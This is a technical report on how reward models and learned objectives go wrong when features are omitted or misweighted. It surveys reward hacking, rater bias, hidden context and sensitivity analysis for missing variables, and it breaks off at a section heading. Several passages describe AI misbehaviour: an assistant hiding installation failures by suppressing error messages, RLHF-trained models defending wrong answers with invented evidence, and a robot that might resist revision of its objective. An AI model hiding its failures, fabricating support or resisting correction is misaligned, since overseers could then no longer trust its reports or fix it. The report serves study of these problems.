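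*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that after a team removes one bias, training exploits other features that go along with quality in the data, so the fix may only replace one bias with another. Reward models still have many weaknesses to exploit. On RM-Bench, a test that *SteerRM* (2026) cites, many did little better than chance in the hard setting, which controls for style.

### When attributes compete for the same resources

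So far this report has only assumed that padding does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why a system will tend to take resources from whatever its objective leaves out, and how much damage this can do.

In this model, a state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum, b. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

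Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state s\*, every attribute k outside the proxy is at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

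Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a state need not be bad. How bad it is depends partly on how low the minimum is. Suppose an answer scores 3 out of 5 for both thoroughness and accuracy, which is worth 9 to the person. If the assistant pads it until thoroughness reaches 5, accuracy falls to 1.4 and the value to 7.8. The model predicts a gain of 4, but the person loses 1.2. The assistant can't go any further because the scale ends at 5.

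Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four scores can add up to at most 100. The best possible state scores 5 on each, for a true utility of 20. If the proxy that the system optimises counts only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the others, for a true utility of 14.1. From a starting state with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops, so an early trial could look like a success. They found that optimisation eventually did net harm whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

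Their second theorem is about losses without limit. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

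What matters for the first condition is how much utility an attribute adds relative to the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio the attribute's sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Suppose U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and increasing an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Then the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising as the attribute grows.

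The running example shows why sensitivity has to fall. If the marking scale had no limits and each extra point of thoroughness always lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, an assistant that maximized thoroughness would reduce true value by 0.6 with every point, without limit. An assistant that maximized accuracy and ignored thoroughness would lose 1.25 points of thoroughness for each point of accuracy, so true value would rise by 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 each time, also without limit. The harm therefore depends on which attribute the designer left out when attributes trade off at a constant rate, whereas every omission eventually does harm when sensitivity falls towards zero.

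### Limiting change and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy that forbids the robot to change any omitted attribute. A gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, but only if the proxy values the included attributes correctly. A learned model may value them incorrectly, as the assistant's does. Even with accuracy held fixed, the assistant would add material that isn't worth the reading time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large set of unlisted attributes.

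People can revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't protect them against the worst case, a robot that gives up a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The best policy with such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. If the proxy consists of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, small changes by an efficient robot are certain to help. The person must revise the proxy before the robot has changed much, so the robot must work slowly enough for people to react.

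Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot keeps all other attributes unchanged. Under further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, this process converges to the best possible state.

Remedies that rely on revising a robot's objective work only if the robot lets people revise it. A robot that treats people's objections as mistakes might not allow this, so the missing feature that makes revision necessary can also make revision harder.

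### When the model counts every attribute

A system can account for every attribute people care about and still go wrong if it trades them off incorrectly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with missing attributes. It studies a system whose objective rises with everything people care about, but at different rates. In one example, a restaurant's purchasing agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

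When the set of possible states is bounded, a system that acts on an incomplete model at least ends on the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that it could end anywhere on that frontier. Even the worst state there maximizes some objective that includes every attribute.

To compare this with an omission, suppose that the squares of thoroughness and accuracy can add up to at most 25 and that neither can be negative. An assistant with the true weights, 1 for thoroughness and 2 for accuracy, produces answers worth 11.2. If it swaps the weights, its answers are worth 8.9. If it ignores accuracy, it reaches 5 for thoroughness and 0 for accuracy, so its answers are worth 5.0. By the theorem, some objective that rises with both features leads to the same 5.0, though it must favor thoroughness more heavily than the swapped weights do. Adding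 accuracy to the model therefore protects people only to the extent that the model also learns roughly how much accuracy matters.

Cross and colleagues also ask whether researchers could catch a dangerous objective by checking how often its values differ from people's. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass any test that allows even one state to be valued wrongly. They imagine an agent that controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The agent values three settings exactly as people do but gives the collision the highest value, so it chooses the collision even though it is wrong about only one setting in four.

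These proofs establish that bad objectives exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

### Missing features and mistaken evaluators

A designer who wants to add a missing feature has to learn its weight from feedback, and feedback can be wrong about the feature too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate the features a person values from the person's beliefs about how much of each is present:

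$$\text{true value} = \sum \text{weight} \times \text{actual amount}, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum \text{weight} \times \text{believed amount}$$

Accuracy is an omitted feature in the strict sense if people can tell that an answer is inaccurate but the model can't detect this. If people misjudge accuracy themselves, the error is in the designer's model of the human, which assumes that feedback reflects how accurate the answer actually is.

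In the running example, suppose raters can't check accuracy and assume from experience that each extra point of thoroughness brings half a point of accuracy. They will rate a padded answer 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 points higher for each point of padding, as the faulty model predicts, so new ratings will confirm the wrong weight. If the designer adds a perfect accuracy score to the model, the regression will give it a weight of zero because the ratings don't depend on actual accuracy, even though people value a point of accuracy at 2.

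### People who want different things

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The term covers omitted features in the strict sense, as well as who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what mistakes they tend to make.

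In one paper's main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that seeing this information costs 80% of users 1 point and gains the other 20% 20 points. The average gain is 3.2 points, and a model fitted to users' ratings would recover it. But if users instead choose between two answers, the one with the information loses 80% of the time, because their choices don't record how much they gain or lose.

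Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on random pairs ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking agrees with average value if the hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every option. The two rankings can differ when an option matters far more to some people than to others, as the grant information does. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons people supply.

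One study tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied to each comparison. The study then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The model trained only on harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, but its judgments of helpfulness were no better than chance. For the model trained on both, the figure was 25.1%.

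Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The spread represents hidden context, so, unlike parameter uncertainty, it doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. In one version, visible features accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. On jailbreak prompts, the new models at first preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the standard model did. With the better version, scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution reduced this rate to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

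In both examples, the omitted variable describes the person or the task, not the options. A designer could deal with it by recording users' incomes or raters' instructions.

### Goals that shape the questions

Recording the variable may not be enough if it also affects which answers people see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialized topics and like the technical answers they receive. A model that doesn't know who is an expert could conclude that people in general like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar connect this to omitted-variable bias, which they say necessarily follows when a model leaves out any cause of people's preferences. That claim is too strong for ratings, where leaving out a feature that is uncorrelated with the others doesn't bias their weights.

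Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every pair of answers had one judgement for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In the original data, people judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while people judging helpfulness asked for help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the goal, helpfulness or harmlessness, matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%. Each model learned from 30,000 comparisons.

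As the share of training pairs in which the person's goal matched the type of prompt rose from 50% to 100%, the simplest model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% on matching pairs and fell from 60.0% to 54.9% on mismatched ones. A more elaborate model had a separate output for each goal, and its training discouraged internal features that could be used to predict the goal. When 90% of the training pairs matched, it was more accurate than the simplest model on mismatched pairs (58.9% against 55.9%). At 100%, its accuracy on those pairs was only 53.5%, because no training example showed how someone interested in helpfulness would judge a prompt meant to provoke harm.

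All the models received the rater's goal as an input, so the experiment shows that a model can fail even when it has the confounding variable, if the data contain too few unusual combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real systems usually don't observe people's goals at all.

### The rater's state of mind

The same person may also judge differently after hours of distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

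They calculate what this could do if 20% of comparisons come from raters in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. If the two answers would otherwise be equally popular, raters would choose the validating one 53% of the time, and the reward model would score it about 0.12 higher. Further training can enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, and small differences in reward change its behaviour more when the penalty is weak. With a penalty strength of 0.1 in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, a difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the validating answer by 3.3.

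Shared working conditions could also make a model overconfident. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they supply about as much information as 48 independent raters. A model that treats them as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 4.6. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift from 50% to 53%.

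All the numbers here are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements from preference raters, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. They propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after disturbing material, which would require records that companies rarely publish. If the effect exists, it is an error in the model of the human. Nobody wants an assistant to satisfy a rater's exhaustion, so a designer who could measure its influence would remove it from the data.

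### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even rested evaluators who agree with one another can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while a person judges it from a log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install a second program that depends on it. A failure that appears in the log is 5 points worse than not trying. If the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages, the outcome is worse by a further amount r, because nobody can fix the problem straight away, but the log looks as though the assistant never tried.

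Let p be the probability that the person, seeing such a log, assigns to a hidden failure. The log then loses p(5 + r) points in the person's eyes, compared with 5 for an open failure. Training therefore favours hiding errors whenever

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If r is 1, the person would have to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up to remove the incentive.

Such a suspicious person creates a different problem. Suppose the second installation is so unlikely to work that the assistant should stop after installing the driver. To this person, stopping looks like a hidden failure, so training favours an attempt that isn't worth making, because its outcome will be visible. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call behaviour that makes results look better than they are deceptive inflation. They prove that if training on such feedback selects a policy worse than the best one, that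 policy must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both, compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that what happens completely determines what the person sees.

The person's values are right throughout this example, but the designer wrongly interprets the feedback as if the person had seen everything. A system that models what the person saw and believed can sometimes recover the true values, and when it can, small errors in its model of those beliefs do only limited damage. It can't recover them in the installation example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The feedback therefore reveals only an average of the values of the two outcomes.

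Lang and colleagues offer theory and constructed examples, but Wen and colleagues found something similar in an experiment cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*. RLHF raised human approval of the models' answers but barely changed their correctness. The models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or cherry-picked.

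## Testing for a missing feature and bounding its effect

A designer can't tell from held-out ratings that the assistant's model is inaccurate, because the wrong weight on thoroughness predicts those ratings better than the right one. The designer has to look for other signs, such as orders that no set of weights can explain or people who seem oddly careless. If nobody can name a likely missing feature, the designer can still calculate how strong one would have to be to change a conclusion.

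### Obeying first and checking the orders

Milli and colleagues propose a test that a robot can run on the orders it receives. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, called the burn-in period. It also takes each order on its own, finds the weights that would make that order most probable, and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. This gives the share of orders that the robot would have followed if each had been the first it received. If the share is close to one, the robot starts using its own judgement after the burn-in, and otherwise it keeps obeying.

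The test relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order if any weights on its features can explain it. An order therefore fails the test only if no weights can explain it. For example, if the robot's only feature is thoroughness, no weight can explain an order for the middle of three answers. If many orders fail, the robot is probably missing a feature.

In simulation, Milli and colleagues had robots obey the first ten orders as a burn-in. Robots with missing features then did better for the person than they had without the test. Robots with all the features did as well as before and still reached the maximum autonomy advantage after the burn-in.

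The test gets weaker as the model gains features. With one feature and ten possible actions, only the two actions at the extremes can be best, so orders given at random would pass 20% of the time. With two independent, normally distributed features, random orders would pass about 55% of the time. With nine features, they would pass 100% of the time, because ten points in nine dimensions are almost always the corners of a single solid, and every corner is the best point in some direction. The simulation had ten features and ten actions, so a robot that lacked one feature would have passed every time.

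A small model has the opposite problem. Suppose people care only about thoroughness and the model is complete, but they give orders carelessly. Some of their orders will be for answers in the middle, which no weight can explain, so the assistant will keep obeying these people indefinitely. The cut-off also matters, because with ten orders, each one changes the share explained by ten percentage points. If the designer requires more than 90%, one unexplained order is enough to make the assistant obey indefinitely.

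The test can also fail when features are correlated, a case the simulation did not include. If the most accurate answer is usually also the most thorough, a person who orders it for its accuracy will pass the check, and the model will treat the order as evidence that the person values thoroughness. The test also works only for maximum-likelihood robots. A robot that averages over a posterior may refuse a first order that its features can explain, because its prior favors a different action, and Milli and colleagues did not find a comparable check for such robots.

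### Estimating how well any hypothesis fits

Bobu and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail check with a graded one. Their robot arm keeps a joint belief about the weights θ and the person's rationality β, and updates both after each input:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta)$$

If some set of weights explains the input well, the robot's belief concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none does, β is low under every set of weights. The robot raises a flag when the most probable β under every set is below a chosen threshold.

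Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What people tried to do | In the model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
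| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β under every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High β on avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low β from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

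The method worked as intended in the first two cases. In the third, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. This is omitted-variable bias, and β did not reveal it. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short path, and their demonstrations produced a low β. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still favored the conclusion that people cared about the laptop, but with less confidence than when they really were avoiding it.

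The last case was a false alarm. The model added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so they looked careless even though the model contained the feature they cared about.

For corrections made while the arm is moving, the full calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed:

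$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

Here u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. A push straight down brings the cup nearer the table efficiently, so it gives a high estimate. A push that tilts the cup upright may also move it towards the table, but inefficiently, so it gives a low estimate.

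To learn what counts as a low estimate, they told 12 more people which feature to correct, then calculated what a robot would have estimated using different subsets of the features. The estimate was significantly higher when the subset included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). A designer could calibrate other models the same way, by hiding known features one at a time. This assumes that an unknown feature would affect the estimate much as the hidden ones do.

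In a user study with a further 12 people, the robot carried the cup too high in some tasks and held it at the wrong angle in others. In half of the tasks, its model lacked the feature that people had to correct. One version of the robot learned equally from every push, and the other learned less from pushes that its features probably could not explain. When the feature was missing, the second version ended up closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). Across the study, people also reported less need to undo things it had wrongly learned (p = 0.0046). When the model contained the feature, the two versions performed about equally. People's ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood their wishes did not differ significantly between the versions.

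The robot improved because it ignored corrections it could not explain, but it never learned to hold the cup upright. The user study supports treating low β as a reason not to change the weights. It does not show that low β is a reason to defer, because it did not test having the robot stop and ask the person.

Like the burn-in test, this method works less well as the model grows. A large model usually contains a hypothesis that fits a single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues therefore expect that detecting a missing feature would take many varied inputs, so that no single wrong hypothesis could explain them all.

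### Asking about features that the data barely cover

Sometimes the designer has listed a feature but the data contain little information about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that a person teaching a robot can attend to only so much at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot then learns how much weight to give distance from people, using behaviour that wasn't meant to teach it about that.

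One method sorts a list of candidate features into three groups. It uses the variance of features in the demonstrations to separate those the person taught well from those they neglected, and a language model to pick out those irrelevant to the task. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. Next, it shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. Because nearly all of that uncertainty is now about the neglected features, the pairs differ mainly in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

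In simulations of two household tasks, the best movements under the learned weights scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with standard question selection, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the rebuilt beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned weights significantly, and combining them improved the weights more than either did alone. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct sorting in that study, so the results show how well the questions work when the diagnosis is right.

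An assistant could use the same idea by asking people to compare two equally thorough answers, one more accurate than the other. Such pairs are rare in data where thoroughness and accuracy go together. People's choices between the two answers show directly whether they care about accuracy, provided that they can check it.

When people had neglected only one feature, explanations telling them to focus on it helped at first, but results got worse as questions accumulated, because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the others. One participant in the user study was not "sure how much to prioritize" the feature. If the language model wrongly judges a feature irrelevant, the method gives it a weight near zero, and answers to the explained questions can't correct this, because the method assumes that people ignored that feature when answering. This is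 close to omitting the feature, which is the problem the method is meant to fix. The robot will also never ask about a feature that nobody put on the list, such as accuracy.

### Careless people and missing features look alike

A low β can mean that people choose carelessly or that the model lacks something they care about. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. A system deciding whether to defer should respond to the two explanations in opposite ways. In the case described earlier, people refused 42% of the replacement answers the assistant offered. Waiting for people's decisions loses 0.21 points per replacement if those refusals are slips, but gains 0.75 if people refuse because the new answer is less accurate.

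The estimated size of β is not enough to tell whether a feature is missing. Attenuation alone can lower the estimate from 1 to about 0.54, and people who care only about thoroughness and have a true β of 0.54 would make almost the same choices. If accuracy and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.5, the two errors described earlier nearly cancel, and the estimate is about 1.1, which would not look low.

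Repeated choices can help, because a random error is unlikely to recur on the same pair of answers, whereas each answer's accuracy stays the same. Suppose people compare pairs of equally thorough answers, then see the same pairs again some weeks later. If they care only about thoroughness, they will be guessing both times, so their two choices will agree half the time. If they also care about accuracy, with the weights in the running example and a correlation of 0.5, their choices will agree about 73% of the time. Thoroughness alone can't account for the extra agreement.

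Repeated ratings give the same information more directly. The thoroughness model leaves a variance of 4 unexplained. When several people rate each answer independently, the ratings of any one answer have a variance of 1, which is noise. The other 3 must come from differences between the answers that the model does not capture.

A designer can also learn from whether different people refuse the same replacements. If refusals were random slips, two people judging the same replacement would both refuse it about 18% of the time. If both refused exactly the replacements that made them worse off, the figure would be 42%. The designer could then look for what the replacements that several people refused have in common.

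Neither a person's consistency nor agreement between people proves that their reasons are good. People may remember their earlier choice and repeat it, or make the same mistake every time, as Bob does if he smokes only because he is addicted. A group of raters can also share a mistake, for instance by all trusting a confident tone. A test that looks only for agreement can also miss a real preference. If users want different things, each may object consistently even though any two of them rarely object in the same cases, so the designer should check each person's consistency as well.

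Repetition separates random slips from stable causes, but somebody still has to judge whether a stable cause is a preference, a bias or a false belief. Until then, it matters how bad each of the two possible errors would be. If slips and good reasons were the only possibilities in the replacement example, waiting would be better on average whenever the probability of good reasons was above about 22%.

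### Bounding the effect of a feature nobody has named

Economists and political scientists often suspect that a regression lacks an important variable but have no data on it. A sensitivity analysis tells them how strong such a variable would have to be to change their conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed one that describes the missing variable by two shares, known as partial R² values. For a model of ratings that includes thoroughness, they are:

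- R²_Y, the share of the variation in ratings left unexplained by the model that the missing feature would explain.
- R²_D, the share of the variation in thoroughness that the missing feature would explain, after the model's other features have explained what they can.

These two shares determine the size of the bias exactly:

$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{R^2_Y \times \frac{R^2_D}{1-R^2_D}}\;\times\;\frac{\text{standard deviation of the unexplained part of the ratings}}{\text{standard deviation of the unexplained part of thoroughness}}$$

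In the running example, accuracy would explain 3 of the 4 units of unexplained variance in the ratings, so R²_Y is 0.75. Accuracy's correlation with thoroughness is 0.5, so R²_D is 0.25. The standard deviations are 2 and 1, so their ratio is 2. The formula gives √(0.75 × 0.25/0.75) × 2 = 1.0, which is the difference between the learned weight of 2.0 and the true weight of 1.0.

A designer who hasn't thought of accuracy can't fill in those numbers but can work backwards from a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is the share that a missing feature would have to explain on both sides, ratings and thoroughness, to reduce the learned weight by a fraction q:

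$$RV_q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f_q^4 + 4f_q^2} - f_q^2\right), \qquad f_q = q \times \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}}$$

The t-value is the weight divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are the number of ratings minus the number of parameters. In the running example, the ratio after q is about 1.

| Change in the learned weight of 2.0 | q | Share needed on both sides |
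|---|---|---|
| Falls to 1.5, the cost of the extra reading time | 25% | 22% |
| Falls to 1.0 | 50% | 39% |
| Falls to 0 | 100% | 62% |

More ratings would not raise these percentages. As the number of ratings rises from 100 to 10,000, the t-value rises from 10 to 100, but the square root of the degrees of freedom grows by about the same factor. Unlike the posterior, a robustness value therefore gives a designer a measure of doubt that more data of the same kind can't remove. *sensemakr*, by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, describes software that calculates it.

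A missing feature doesn't change the conclusion if it explains less than the robustness value, here 39%, of both the variation in thoroughness and the remaining variation in ratings. If it explains more than that of one and less of the other, the designer has to use the full formula. Accuracy explains only 25% of the variation in thoroughness, but it still halves the weight because it explains 75% of the remaining variation in ratings. So a designer can't trust the weight just because no missing feature could explain 39% of the variation in thoroughness.

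Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend a worst-case calculation, in which the missing feature explains all the remaining variation in ratings. In the running example, such a feature would need to explain only 20% of the variation in thoroughness to halve the weight and 50% to reduce it to zero.

Repeated ratings can make this worst case less extreme. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, studies regressions in which everyone in a group has the same value of the variable of interest, such as people in a county exposed to the same rise in sea level. In these regressions, bias can come only from differences between groups. In one published study of climate attitudes, only 32% of the unexplained variation was between counties, and accounting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

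The same argument works for an assistant, because all the ratings of one answer share that answer's thoroughness. With enough ratings of each answer, a designer would find that 3 of the 4 units of unexplained variance lie between answers, so R²_Y can be at most 0.75. To halve the weight, accuracy would then have to explain 25% of thoroughness instead of 20%, and 25% is the share it explains in this example.

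### Judging how strong a missing feature could be

It can be hard to judge whether a missing feature of the required strength could exist, so Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a known feature. They re-examined a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people who had been physically injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. The attackers had little information about individuals but targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest predictor of who was harmed within a village. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain about 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of the variation in injury, and would leave 77% of the estimated effect. A variable three times as strong would leave 32%.

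Cinelli and Hazlett warn against reading the known variable's strength off the fitted regression, because the missing variable distorts that too. In one simulation, the true effect was zero and the missing variable was exactly as strong as the observed one. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. Adjusting for the missing variable using the strength read off the regression lowered the estimate only to 0.31, whereas their corrected bound gave zero.

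The bound depends on which measured feature the missing one is compared with. A team building a chatbot might assume that no missing feature matters more than formatting, which is easy to measure. If the model omits accuracy, and people care far more about accuracy than formatting, the bound will be much too narrow. Cinelli and Hazlett say that weak comparisons make results look safer than they are, and they decline to set a universal threshold for a good robustness value.

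### Extending the bound to machine learning

All of these calculations are for linear regression. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend them to flexible models, including those that machine learning methods fit. They ask about an average effect, for example how much the expected rating changes, on average, when an answer becomes slightly more thorough. The bias in that effect is a product of four numbers:

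$$|\text{bias}| = |\rho| \times C_Y \times C_D \times S$$

S is a scale that the designer can estimate from the data. C_Y and C_D measure how large an error the missing feature could cause in modeling the ratings and thoroughness. In the simplest case, they reduce to the two partial R² terms in the linear formula. The new term, ρ, is the correlation between those two errors. It matters because a feature can strongly affect both the ratings and thoroughness without causing bias. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, one quantity depends on the square of a hidden variable and the other depends on the variable itself. The hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in both, but leaving it out causes no bias because the variable and its square are uncorrelated.

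A designer who knows nothing about ρ or C_Y can assume the worst for both and judge only C_D. Suppose the designer in the running example believes that no missing feature explains more than 25% of thoroughness. The bias is then at most √(0.25/0.75) × 2, or about 1.15, so the true weight is between 0.85 and 3.15. Chernozhukov and colleagues also show how to calculate confidence intervals for such bounds when the estimates come from a machine learning model.

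The extension covers models that predict ratings, but not the weights of a Bradley-Terry model. The theorem applies only to effects that are linear functions of the model's predictions. The average change in the probability that people pick an answer meets this requirement, but a Bradley-Terry weight does not, because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. If a missing feature is unrelated to thoroughness, R²_D and the bound are both zero, yet the Bradley-Terry weight still shrinks (attenuation). A team that trains on comparisons could instead bound the average change in choice probabilities.

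Cinelli and Hazlett, Chernozhukov and colleagues, and Strezhnev apply their methods to questions in social science, such as retirement savings and attitudes to peace. None of them tests a reward model. To test one, a team would first have to choose a measurable feature, such as length, because a neural network has no single weight for thoroughness.

### Why a bound on a weight is not a bound on a decision

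A bound on the weight is useful for some decisions, such as the earlier one about whether to add correct material that loses 1.5 points for reading time and doesn't change accuracy. If the thoroughness weight could be between 0.85 and 3.15, the addition might or might not be worth making, so the assistant should ask. It should still ask after 10,000 ratings, even though its posterior then implies that asking is pointless. But the range depends on the designer's judgement. If the designer believed that no missing feature could explain more than 5% of thoroughness, the range would be 1.54 to 2.46, and the assistant would add the material without asking.

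Most decisions involve several weights, and a missing feature can distort all of them at once. In the earlier formatting example, leaving out accuracy raised the weight on thoroughness and made the weight on formatting negative. A designer with separate bounds for the two weights could not tell which errors can occur together. Combining the worst case for each might mean guarding against a missing feature that could not exist. Checking only one weight could miss the error that changed the decision.

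Correcting the thoroughness weight would not stop the assistant from padding its answers, because even exact weights would leave out the missing feature's own contribution. The partial R² values do not limit that contribution either, because they describe how accuracy varied among the answers that people rated, and the assistant can write answers less accurate than any of those. To bound the effect on the decision, the designer would need to know how much the assistant's options could differ in a feature that nobody has measured.

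## Deciding whether to add features

A designer who can name a missing feature will usually try to measure it and add it to the model. This corrects the learned weights if no other feature is missing. Otherwise, it can make a correct weight wrong, even as the model's predictions of ratings improve and its uncertainty falls.

### When extra features do little harm

*To Omit or to Include?* (Mändli and Rönkkö, 2023) describes two camps in management research on how to handle a variable that may or may not matter. One recommends leaving it out. The other follows econometrics textbooks and recommends including it, because omitting a relevant variable biases the estimates, while including an irrelevant one only makes them less precise. The paper's simulations mostly support the second camp.

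To see why, give the people in the running example a third concern. They still like thoroughness and accuracy, but they dislike answers that take effort to read:

$$\text{rating} = 1 \times \text{thoroughness} + 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 2 \times \text{effort} + \text{noise}$$

All three features and the noise have variance 1. Thorough answers tend to be more accurate and to take more effort to read, with a correlation of 0.5 in each case. Accuracy and effort are uncorrelated.

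A model with all three features learns the right weights, and after 10,000 ratings its standard error on thoroughness is 0.014. Suppose the designer adds a formatting score that people don't care about, and that this score has a correlation of 0.5 with thoroughness and zero with the other two features. The expected weight on thoroughness stays at 1.0, and the expected weight on formatting is zero. The standard error on thoroughness rises to 0.020, and doubling the number of ratings would bring it back to 0.014.

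This case is favourable because the model includes every relevant feature, the extra features are harmless, and there are plenty of data. Milli and colleagues' simulated robots with superfluous features were in the same position, so they still reached the maximum advantage.

Adding features is guaranteed to remove omitted-variable bias only if the longer model is complete. *On the Ambiguous Consequences of Omitting Variables* (De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi) compares a short regression with a longer one that may also omit relevant variables. If the longer regression does omit some, its bias may be no smaller than the short one's.

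### A relevant feature that makes a weight wrong

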